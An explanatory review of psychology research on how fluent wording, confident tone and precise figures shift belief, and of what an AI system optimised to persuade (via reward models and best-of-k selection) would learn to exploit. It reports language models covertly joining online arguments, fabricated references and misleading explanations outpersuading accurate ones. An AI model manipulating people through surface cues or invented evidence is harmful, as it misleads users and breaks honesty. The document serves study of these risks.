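# Fluent wording, confident tone and precise numbers in AI persuasion: how strong they are and how easily an optimiser would find them

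## The three cues and how their effect on belief is measured

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write in ordinary language. They can persuade readers by offering better reasons or by changing how a claim is worded. Psychologists have long studied three features of wording: how easy it is to understand, how confident it sounds, and how precise its numbers are. Each is a surface cue, a feature of wording that can change belief without adding evidence for the claim. It is an open question whether a system rewarded for changing minds would find these cues more easily than it would find better arguments.

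To keep the cues apart, suppose a town called Eastmere has opened bus lanes and someone wants the residents to think well of the lanes.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Following the introduction of bus lanes in Eastmere, average passenger waiting times fell by about a fifth. |
| Easier to read | Eastmere put in bus lanes. People now wait about a fifth less for their bus. |
| More confident | There is no doubt whatever that, following the introduction of bus lanes in Eastmere, average passenger waiting times fell by about a fifth. |
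| With an exact figure | Following the introduction of bus lanes in Eastmere, average passenger waiting times fell by 19.7%. |

A resident checking the claim would ask who timed the buses, at how many stops, and whether waits also fell in towns with no new lanes. None of the four versions includes this information.

An exact figure such as 19.7% is a stronger claim than "about a fifth" because it rules out values such as 18% and 21%, but that doesn't make it better supported. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off in which a coarse estimate is less informative than a fine one but more likely to be accurate. Without a source, the exact figure is therefore more likely to be wrong than the rounded one.

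A listener can still learn something about a speaker from their wording. Someone who has seen the timings may well speak without hedging, and someone with the spreadsheet open may well quote the decimal. How much the wording helps depends on cue validity, which is how well a cue predicts truth in the setting where people meet it. A language model can write all four Eastmere sentences from the same information, or from none, so a cue that is fairly valid when neighbours talk may be much less valid in a chat window.

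### Ease of processing

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read, hear or understand. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people are sensitive to this feeling but poor at telling where it came from. Difficulty caused by a muddled argument feels much the same as difficulty caused by bad light. When people trace the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as an awkward font, the difficulty stops affecting their judgment of the content.

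Researchers produce fluency in several quite different ways:

- Repetition makes a statement easier to process because the reader has met it before. People tend to rate such statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.
- Legibility concerns the print itself. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, people were likelier to judge a statement true in dark blue letters on white than in light blue ones.
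- Simple wording cuts the work of getting from the words to the meaning.
- Rhyme leaves the meaning roughly alone and smooths the sound. Brashier and Marsh (2020), in *Judging Truth*, give the example "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", which people found more apt than the same saying with "unmasks" at the end.

Psychologists call the ease of making out words perceptual fluency, and the ease of grasping their meaning conceptual fluency. Legible type increases the first, simple wording increases the second, and repetition increases both. Schwarz treats the resulting feeling as much the same whatever produced it, which would mean that results from experiments with pale ink also apply to simpler sentences. Wänke and Undorf (2024), in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, dispute this because in their evidence conceptual fluency affected truth judgments more than perceptual fluency did. The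 disagreement matters for AI because a chatbot's output can vary in wording and repetition, while the app's designer usually sets the font. Experiments on legibility are therefore only indirect evidence about AI persuasion.

Judging whether a claim is true by how easy it is to process is often sensible. Brashier and Marsh point out that people hear the true version of a fact, such as that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina, more often than any single false version. Ease and truth therefore go together in ordinary life, and people learn the link. They can also unlearn it, as participants did when they adjusted their judgments after feedback that contradicted the link.

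### Confidence and exact figures

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace it to a theoretical proposal that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know, and listeners weigh what they hear in proportion to that confidence. If one of two friends has heard good reports of a restaurant and the other knows nothing about it, both eat better when the second defers to the first's confidence. The proposal covers only people who want the same outcome. A used-car dealer's confidence should persuade nobody, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not the car lasts. A chatbot whose operator wants to shift votes is in the dealer's position, though its user may well assume it shares their interests.

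The heuristic also fails when a source's confidence doesn't match its knowledge. A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought each adviser was. Their preference between advisers doesn't show that they changed their opinions about any stock.

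Numerical precision is how finely a speaker states a figure, as in 2,611 against 2,600. The same quantity can be stated more or less precisely. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers take an estimate in finer units to be more precise and have more confidence in it. They attribute this to listeners assuming that a cooperative speaker chose that level of detail for a reason. Their paper *The power of precise numbers* (2013) reports that $29.75 pulled people's own estimates toward it more than $30 did, but only when the number was relevant to the task and came from a human communicator. Whether people make the same assumption about a chatbot is a separate empirical question.

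Precision and confidence partly overlap as cues. In research by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, volunteers inferred advisers' confidence from their precision and preferred the precise advisers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. An exact figure may therefore work partly by making the adviser sound sure.

### Rated truth, reliance on advice and change of opinion

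Studies of these cues measure at least three different things, and "more persuasive" can mean any of them.

To measure rated truth, experimenters ask participants to read a single statement, such as "the first windmills were built in Persia", and mark how true it seems, often on a six-point scale. Ratings lean towards "true" even without a cue. In experiments by Brashier and Marsh, claims that participants had not seen before averaged 0.30 points above the middle of such a scale. Experimenters therefore have to compare two versions of a claim, because comparing one version with the midpoint would count people's ordinary willingness to believe as part of the cue's effect.

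Reliance on advice is how far people move towards what an adviser tells them. The usual experiment asks a participant for an estimate, shows an adviser's estimate, and lets the participant revise. The score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears 500 and settles on 437 has given the advice a weight of 0.37, which is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. The 16-point gap between the last two is a rough guide to how much a cue could raise the weight if it made a poor adviser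 look like a good one.

Change of opinion is the outcome closest to what people fear from AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, had them talk with a language model, and asked again. The effect is the difference between their average agreement afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If people who talked with the model average 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. This means a difference of 8 points on the agreement scale, not that 8% of people changed sides. The same average could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way.

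An effect on one of these outcomes may not carry over to another. An Eastmere resident may find the easier sentence truer and still oppose the bus lanes because she drives and has lost her parking space. Her neighbour may adopt an adviser's figure only because he had none of his own, and have no view on the lanes before or after. Brashier and Marsh make this distinction in their review, which covers judgments about objective truth but not attitudes, and therefore leaves out research on persuasion.

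There is some evidence that effects carry over from one outcome of a persuasive message to another. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies that compared two forms of a persuasive message. It treated effects on belief, attitude, intention and behaviour as interchangeable because earlier work had found their averages to be equivalent. This is a fair reason to expect some carry-over among outcomes of persuasive messages, but a weaker reason to expect it from a list of trivia, where nobody is arguing for anything. Another difficulty, raised by Schwarz, is that fluency has more influence when it changes from one item to the next. A truth-rating study can mix easy and hard statements in one list, whereas someone chatting with a single fluent model may meet no such contrast.

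### Reading an effect size

Studies use different rating scales, so comparing them requires a common unit. Suppose 100 people rate the plain Eastmere sentence on a six-point scale and another 100 rate the easier one. The averages are 3.5 and 3.7, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The standardised difference, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the easier version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the plain one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

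Some researchers report the same kind of gap as a correlation, r, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.10 converts to a d of about 0.20. For small effects d is about twice r, so comparing an r from one paper directly with a d from another misjudges their relative size by a factor of about two. Converting a shift in percentage points to d also requires the standard deviation of the answers. A shift of 5 points is a d of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 25 points, and 0.25 if it is 20.

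Now suppose that twenty teams repeat the Eastmere experiment, each with 200 people. The average d is again 0.2, but the true effect differs from one setting to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average comes to about 0.055. Two ranges follow, and people often confuse them:

- The 95% confidence interval is the plausible range for the average effect: 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.055, or 0.09 to 0.31.
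- The 95% prediction interval is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall: 0.2 ± 2.1 × √(0.2² + 0.055²), or −0.24 to 0.64.

So the easier wording helps on average but could still backfire in the next town. Real data often look like this. For humour in persuasive messages, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate a mean r of 0.119, with a confidence interval from 0.060 to 0.178 and a prediction interval from −0.300 to 0.500. For including more evidence, the mean is 0.225 (a d of about 0.46) and the prediction interval runs from 0.040 to 0.395, all above zero. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that people often misread these numbers, which describe the difference between two messages and can be close to zero even when both messages are very effective.

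### What a persuasion optimiser is

A persuasion optimiser is any process that generates messages and keeps or reinforces those that score best on a measure of persuasion. For example, a campaign worker is running one by hand if she tests each of ten slogans on a hundred people, keeps the one that scores best and writes ten variations on it, even if she doesn't know why it did best.

Software can replace both the writer and the test audience. A reward model replaces the audience by learning to predict a score for a reply, such as human approval or later change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in a later experiment. The reward model scored them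 all, and the participant saw only the top one. This method is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

Best-of-k selects from a model's drafts without changing the model. If twelve drafts give the same facts in different tones, it can only select a tone. Preference training changes the model, making it more likely to produce replies that human raters, or models of those raters, prefer. Developers commonly use it to make chatbots helpful, without persuasion in mind, and the score then measures approval. Approval can differ from belief change, because people may like a reply that left their beliefs unchanged or dislike one that changed them.

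Either way, the process favours replies that score highly, even when the score is wrong. If a reward model overrates confident replies, people will receive confident replies whether or not confidence changes their beliefs.

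## Three views of what an AI optimised to persuade would exploit

A persuasion optimiser needs no theory of persuasion, because it keeps whatever scores well. Predicting what will score well does take a theory, and there are grounds for three different predictions:

- On the easy-route view, people judge messages by ease and manner because checking the content is hard work. An optimiser would therefore find surface cues first.
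- On the valid-cue view, people respond to these cues because they usually go with truth, and stop responding when they don't. An optimiser that leaned on them would wear them out.
- On the evidence view, facts and arguments do most of the persuading, and AI has made them cheap. An optimiser would learn to supply more of them.

Much of the psychology behind these views is older than chatbots and is about people. Most of the conclusions about optimisers are inferences from that work.

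### The easy-route view

1. Checking the content of a message takes effort, and people receive too many messages to check them all.
2. People who don't check judge by what is easy to notice, such as how smoothly the text reads, how sure the writer sounds or how exact the figures look.
3. A writer can add these features to any claim on any topic, true or false, at almost no cost.
4. A good argument fits one topic, and for some claims no good argument exists.
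5. An optimiser tends to find a change that helps everywhere before one that helps in a single case.

It follows that an AI optimised to persuade would exploit surface cues before it found better arguments.

Two psychological models of persuasion support the premises about people. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) offers an explanation for conflicting experimental results. For instance, an expert speaker was more persuasive in some studies, no more persuasive in others, and sometimes less. The explanation depends on elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. Suppose the Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. A listener who changes her mind after researching the reform and recalculating her own taxes has taken the central route. A listener who backs it because he trusts the Secretary has taken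 the peripheral route, on which a simple cue changes an attitude without any scrutiny of the arguments. The two listeners are near opposite ends of a continuum of elaboration.

How much people elaborate on a message depends on their motivation and ability. They elaborate more when the issue affects them, when they know something about it and when nothing distracts them. As motivation or ability falls, people rely more on cues and less on arguments. Petty and Cacioppo consider this sensible, since anyone who scrutinised every message would have no time for anything else.

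However, in Petty and Cacioppo's model, a surface feature of a message can do more than act as a shortcut, or "peripheral cue". It can also serve as an argument, or change how much people think and in which direction. Petty and Cacioppo list comprehensibility among the things that enable people to think about a message. An easier version of the Eastmere claim might therefore help a tired resident notice that nobody has said who timed the buses. On this account, plain wording should help a strong case but could hurt a weak one, so it would help less reliably than the easy-route view requires.

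Chaiken (1980) set out the other model. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes its later form, in which people think about messages in two modes. Systematic processing is careful reasoning about all the available information. Heuristic processing applies a learned rule to an easily noticed cue. The paper's examples of such rules include "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength".

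Two principles determine how much effort a person puts into judging a message. Under the least effort principle, people prefer the mode that takes less effort when other things are equal. Under the sufficiency principle, they keep going until they are as confident in their judgment as they want to be. Suppose an Eastmere resident is 50% confident in her opinion of the bus lanes and wants to be 70% confident. If an assured tone raises her confidence to 70%, she stops reading. If it raises it only to 60%, she reads the argument, provided she has time. If the council then proposes a lane outside her own house, she may want to be 90% confident, and tone alone is unlikely to raise her confidence that far. So a cue can influence her opinion directly, and it can also make her stop reading before she reaches the weak part of the case.

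The two modes can work at once. A confident tone and a good survey might each add something to a reader's opinion. The survey might matter so much that the tone has no effect, or the tone might affect how she interprets a survey with mixed results. Chaiken and Ledgerwood add that people who want to defend a position pick the rules that suit it, trusting experts who agree with them and finding reasons to distrust those who don't. Cues may therefore be easy to add on any topic but not work on every audience.

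Schwarz gives a reason why making a claim easy to process might have a large effect on whether people believe it. People judge whether a claim is true by considering whether others believe it, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it and whether the source is credible. They can answer each question by careful analysis or by how easy the claim feels to process, and ease favours "yes" to all five, so a writer who makes a text easier doesn't need to know which question a reader is asking.

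Some recent work on AI takes the same view. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) studies language models that covertly took part in online arguments. It draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking to suggest that fluent arguments matched to a reader's identity may exploit mental shortcuts, especially on emotional subjects, but this is the paper's motivation, not one of its findings. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, states more firmly that AI's fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is.

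The premise about search order is more plausible for training than for best-of-k selection, because it depends on how widely a change can be reused. During training, a tone that adds one point on each of 20 topics earns more total reward than an argument that adds five points on one topic. Best-of-k selection chooses separately for each reply, so being reusable gives a change no advantage, and the five-point argument will be picked whenever one of the drafts contains it.

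Researchers also dispute whether an easy route to persuasion exists. Both models assume two qualitatively different ways of being persuaded, but Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for a single one. If they are right, readers treat both a confident tone and a bus survey as evidence, and the two differ in how relevant they seem and how hard they are to take in. An optimiser would still favour tone if readers gave it enough weight, but nothing about how the mind works would guarantee that they do.

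### The valid-cue view

1. People depend on what others tell them, and speakers sometimes gain by misleading them. Listeners can go on benefiting only if they filter what they hear.
2. Ease, confidence and precision are useful filters, because in ordinary life they go with truth more often than with falsehood.
3. Listeners give a cue less weight when it stops going with truth.
4. An optimiser that adds a cue to every message, true or false, breaks its link with truth.

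Cues would then give an AI persuader an advantage that is small, or that fades as people get used to it.

The argument about filtering comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Sperber, Clément, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and colleagues. Listeners want true and relevant information. Speakers want to produce some effect on their listeners, and a falsehood may do that better. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain so much from deception that listeners might do better to stop listening. People nevertheless communicate all the time, so they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit overall. Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance.

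Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people move confidently among strangers because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Listeners check whether the source is competent and benevolent, and whether the content fits what they already know. There is still some room for the easy route. Sperber and colleagues concede that fitting trust to each speaker, topic and occasion takes a lot of mental work, so people often fall back on general impressions.

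Sperber and colleagues dispute the idea that people believe first and check later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found that distracted participants later remembered statements as true even though he had labelled them false. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody can conclude anything from learning that a statement like "A Monishna is a star", which came from his lesson in made-up vocabulary, is false. In later experiments, participants did not automatically accept statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". People may therefore accept trivial statements without checking them and still resist a claim that matters to them, such as one about their taxes.

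#### Why ease can be a reasonable guide

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask whether people are justified in using ease as a sign of truth. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives true answers often enough, and they set the bar at better than chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an easily processed statement is true is

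P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They apply this only to statements that a person has met before. Repetition makes a false statement as easy as a true one, so P(easy | true) equals P(easy | false), the two terms cancel, and the expression reduces to P(true). A familiar statement is therefore more likely true than false if most of what the person has heard is true.

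The benefit of trusting familiar statements is modest even when most of them are true. Suppose 90% are true and a person calls 60% of them "true", which is roughly what people do. She would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). That would fall to 50% if only half of the statements were true, and to 40% if none were.

Reber and Unkelbach have little direct evidence on how much of what people hear is true. Like Brashier and Marsh, they expect the true version of a fact to circulate most widely. They add that true statements are consistent with one another, which makes them easier to process, and that speakers mostly say what they believe.

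A reviewer of their paper showed how heavily its argument depends on counting only statements that people have already met. Suppose one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements and one in 1,000 of the false ones are easy to process. An easy statement then has a 25% chance of being true, up from 0.1% for statements in general, but it is still probably false.

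A language model can write claims that nobody has seen before and make them easy to process through wording alone, so the argument from repetition doesn't cover them. Reber and Unkelbach also name marketing and political campaigns as exceptions, since campaigners can repeat false information to exploit people's trust in what is familiar. An AI optimised to persuade would often work in these settings. Their argument explains well why people trust what is easy to process, but it is a poor reason to rely on ease when someone is trying to persuade them.

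Their answer is that people can learn what ease means in a given setting. Experienced readers of murder mysteries know that the easy and obvious solution is never the right one, but they don't apply this rule to the rest of life. Chatbot users might likewise learn to discount smooth prose from a chatbot while still trusting it elsewhere.

#### Why confidence and exact figures can be reasonable guides

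The usual explanation of why confidence and precision persuade starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that conversation is cooperative and that listeners expect speakers to follow certain norms. These include trying to say what is true and not saying anything without adequate evidence. If you tell someone you have a seashell in your pocket, she believes you because you have committed yourself to its being there, whereas if you showed it to her, she would believe it because she had seen it.

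Sounding confident strengthens a speaker's commitment to her claim. According to *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), an experimental study of how people judge confident speakers, it invites more trust and puts more of her reputation at stake. That risk gives people with weak evidence a reason to hedge, which keeps confidence a reliable sign of accuracy. Listeners can then presume at first that a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy, and withdraw their trust if it doesn't. Zhang and Schwarz's explanation of the effect of precise numbers also relies on listeners expecting speakers to be cooperative.

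The account depends on speakers facing consequences for their mistakes. A neighbour who is confidently wrong about the buses will be reminded of it for months. A chatbot that tells 100,000 people the same falsehood in separate conversations loses standing only with those who find out, and they may never discuss it with each other. Its operator may suffer if the press reports it, but that check is weaker and slower than the one that keeps neighbours careful.

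#### How a cue loses its value

A worked example shows what optimisation does to a valid cue. An adviser is right 60% of the time. She sounds confident in 80% of her right answers and in 30% of her wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Sounds hesitant | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Her confidence is very useful to a listener, who can rely on the 60 confident answers and look up the other 40. If she sounds confident in a share *a* of her right answers and a share *b* of her wrong ones, the share of confident answers that are right is

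0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*)

Now suppose her employer rewards her for being believed. She begins to sound confident in 95% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, so a confident answer is now right only 70% of the time. Eventually she sounds confident in every answer, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the figure falls to 60%. She is right as often as before, but her listeners can no longer use her confidence to decide which answers to look up.

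The adviser gains for as long as listeners keep treating a confident answer as 80% reliable, which could be a while. Suppose a listener checks ten confident answers and finds six right. An adviser who really was right 80% of the time would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of lower reliability. The chance of such an adviser getting 30 or fewer right out of 50 is about one in 1,000. Someone who uses an adviser daily to forecast the weather could plausibly make 50 checks, but an Eastmere resident who asks a chatbot whether bus lanes are a good idea may never learn whether its answer was right.

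Even a listener who does find out needs some knowledge of the subject to tell the true answers from the false ones. Kubsch uses terms from signal detection theory to separate two parts of vigilance. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much she trusts claims in general. Once every answer sounds confident, the listener can lower her trust in all of them, but this makes her doubt the true answers as much as the false ones.

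Kubsch's position lies between the easy-route and valid-cue views. He accepts that people automatically check incoming claims against what they know, but thinks they vary in whether they act on their doubts when a text is fluent and confident. He describes AI as a case where "the source side has been emptied and the surface optimized", which leaves readers less to go on besides the surface. If so, the same vigilance that works tolerably well among neighbours might work badly with a chatbot.

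### The evidence view

1. People who care about a question change their minds mainly in response to information and reasons that bear on it.
2. A good argument can work without trust in the person who makes it.
3. Finding relevant facts and answering objections used to take time and expertise. AI can do both in seconds, on almost any topic.
4. Language models already write fluently and sound sure of themselves, so more polish gains them little.

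An optimiser would therefore make its largest gains by changing the content of its messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to holding this view about AI. They found that conversations with more fact-checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Adding evidence also had one of the more dependable effects in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of ordinary persuasive messages. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which emotionally framed AI messages appeared less persuasive than logical ones.

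Petty and Cacioppo's model also partly supports the evidence view. They hold that attitudes formed by thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counterarguments better than attitudes formed from cues. If they are right, an optimiser scored on opinion a minute after the conversation might favour tone, whereas one scored on opinion a month later should favour arguments.

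The premise about trust goes back to a case that troubled Grice. Someone who lays out a logical argument expects the audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because she said it. Suppose a chatbot tells an Eastmere resident that a bus lane carries 40 buses an hour with 30 people in each, and that it used to carry 900 cars an hour with 1.2 people in each. She can work out for herself that the lane now moves 1,200 people an hour instead of 1,080. But she still has to take those four figures on trust, so the argument reduces her dependence on the source without removing it. A persuader who can't win with the real numbers can invent numbers that support its case.

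Even on the evidence view, an optimiser rewarded for changing minds can gain from false claims if readers accept them as evidence. Information density includes false claims as well as true ones. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that an advanced model had drafted without consulting the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites work in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

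A harder problem for the view is that the sheer number of facts can itself be a surface cue. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among their peripheral cues, and Chaiken suggests that people may agree with a message because it is long or makes many points. A reader who sees fifteen statistics about buses may assume the argument has some merit without taking in any of them. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the number of facts the same and vary how well they support the conclusion. If weak facts persuade as well as strong ones, information density is a surface cue, and the best example of one for the easy-route view.

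### Where the views part

Four questions separate the views.

| Question | Easy-route view | Valid-cue view | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is each cue's effect? | Large enough to matter on most topics | Largest where the cue usually goes with truth | Small |
| Does it survive feedback? | Mostly, since people rarely check | No, people discount the cue or even reverse it | Of little importance either way |
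| How strong is it beside evidence? | Stronger, except for readers with time and a stake in the issue | Weak once people have a better guide to truth | Much weaker |
| What does optimisation select? | Simple, confident, exact-sounding text | Cues at first, then whatever people haven't learned to discount | More facts and arguments, true or false |

The easy-route view could still hold if the effect were small. A cue that moves opinion by half a point may be worth adding to every message if it is easy to find and has no downside. The outcome measured also matters, because Reber and Unkelbach explain how people rate the truth of statements, the work on vigilance is mostly about whom people rely on, and the dual-process models are about attitudes. A large effect of ease of processing on rated truth would support the easy-route view only if it carried over to opinions.

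The easy-route and valid-cue views could both be right about feedback, but for different subjects. People who use a chatbot for directions or football scores soon learn when it was wrong. On immigration or tax policy they may get no clear answer for years, so a cue could keep its influence there after losing it elsewhere. But people might carry the lesson from one subject to the other, and finding out whether they do would take an experiment.

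An experiment that compares cues with evidence has to vary both, because changing only the tone doesn't show how much tone would matter next to a good argument. It also has to vary readers' interest in the topic, because on both dual-process models, a cue that works on people who are skimming should have much less effect on people with a personal stake, such as those whose street is about to get a bus lane.

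What an optimiser selects depends partly on whose reactions it is scored on. If people are still scoring the AI's messages when they learn to discount confidence, the reward for sounding confident disappears, but a reward model trained on conversations from before that change will keep rewarding it.

The cues and the evidence can also be hard to separate in the output. "Waiting times fell by 19.7%" gives an exact figure and makes a claim that someone could check. If a trained model produces many such sentences, its output fits both the easy-route view, because of the decimals, and the evidence view, because of the facts. To tell which view is right, researchers would have to test those sentences against versions that keep the facts but round the numbers.

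## How much ease of processing changes what people believe

On the easy-route view, people should believe a claim noticeably more when it is easier to process. The best evidence comes from repetition. People rate a statement as somewhat truer if they have seen or heard it before, whether it is trivia, a headline, an opinion or an advertising claim. Legible print, concrete wording and rhyme are closer to a language model's fluent writing, but their effects are smaller or less reliable. Almost all of this research measures how true people rate a statement, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people rely on advice or change their opinions.

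### Repetition

In the standard experiment, participants first read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of a mix of these statements and new ones. Experimenters measure the illusory truth effect as the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones. They usually choose statements that few people could check from memory. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023) gives an example from the 1977 study that began this research, the claim that when a Malaysian man goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes too.

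*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The simple average, given in its *Supplementary Information*, is g = 0.57, but small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The estimate after correcting for this is 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

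The effect varies widely between studies. The variation that Ye and colleagues report implies a 95% prediction interval from about −0.5 to 1.25, so a new study could plausibly find a very large effect, no effect or a reversed one. Some of the variation comes from differences in design, such as whether experimenters told participants which statements were false. The variation also makes the correction for small studies less trustworthy, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

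*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, found an effect of about d = 0.50 for the same comparison. The newer estimate is lower because of the correction. Without it, the newer average is slightly higher than the old one. Both meta-analyses support a real effect, and they differ mainly on how much unpublished work would reduce it.

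Ye and colleagues left out experiments in which people met a statement several times before judging it, and experiments that asked about agreement instead of truth. Their 0.37 is therefore the effect of one earlier encounter on rated truth. It varied with the kind of statement and with what happened when people first read it:

| Condition | Effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
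| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 | 73 |
| People first did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 | 213 |
| People first judged whether they were true | 0.10 | 78 |
| Same words the second time | 0.36 | 350 |
| Same meaning in different words | 0.63 | 16 |
| No sign at first of whether a statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
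| A sign at first that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |

The figure for different words rests on only 16 effects, and the gap between it and the figure for identical words could easily be chance. It is still evidence that repeating a claim in different words can make people believe it more, and a language model can reword a claim many times. Ye and colleagues suggest that the figure for headlines is low because the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard, and because researchers often chose headlines without checking that people were unsure about them.

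The effect of repetition seems to depend most on what people are doing when they first see a claim. It nearly disappears if they first judge whether the claim is true. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues report the same pattern for advertising claims in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. A chatbot user who asks whether bus lanes cut waiting times is already thinking about accuracy. Someone who reads the same claim in an email the chatbot drafted for him may not be, so repetition might have more influence there, although these experiments did not involve chatbots.

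General warnings did little. The effect was 0.34 when experimenters warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Telling people after the first reading which statements had been false worked better. It reversed the effect to −0.90, so people rated those statements as less true than new ones. With a simple "false" label, the effect was 0.27. The −0.90 figure comes from only seven effects and the 0.27 figure from only five, so it is uncertain which correction works better.

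The valid-cue view predicts that people will stop trusting familiar statements when many of them are false. Ye and colleagues found instead that familiarity increased belief by about the same amount whatever share of the statements was true. But most participants had no way of finding out what that share was. The result therefore counts against the idea that people sense a cue's validity automatically, though they could still learn it from feedback.

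#### How long the effect lasts

If ease of processing fades as memory fades, the effect should fade too. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested this with British adults, who first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. They then rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). The same people rated a different 16 of the original statements and 16 more new ones after a day, a week and a month. The analysis covered 567 people.

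| Time since first reading | Repeated | New | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The last column shows each difference divided by the spread of individual ratings. Many studies divide by the spread of people's average ratings instead, which is narrower and gives larger numbers. The column is therefore useful for comparing delays within this study, but not for comparing this study with others.

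Neither meta-analysis found such a clear decline. The 2010 figures were 0.48 for tests on the same day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. But the meta-analyses compared studies that used different statements and tasks, whereas Henderson and colleagues changed only the delay. Their result is better evidence on the effect of delay, though it comes from one experiment on trivia.

The decline also counts against the theory that people ignore ease of processing once they know where it came from. The effect was strongest straight after the first reading, when the repetition is most obvious, but under this theory it should have been weakest then.

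If repeated claims in a conversation behave like repeated trivia, repetition would have almost five times as much effect on immediate ratings as on ratings a month later. A persuasion optimiser scored on immediate ratings would therefore favour repetition more than one scored on lasting belief.

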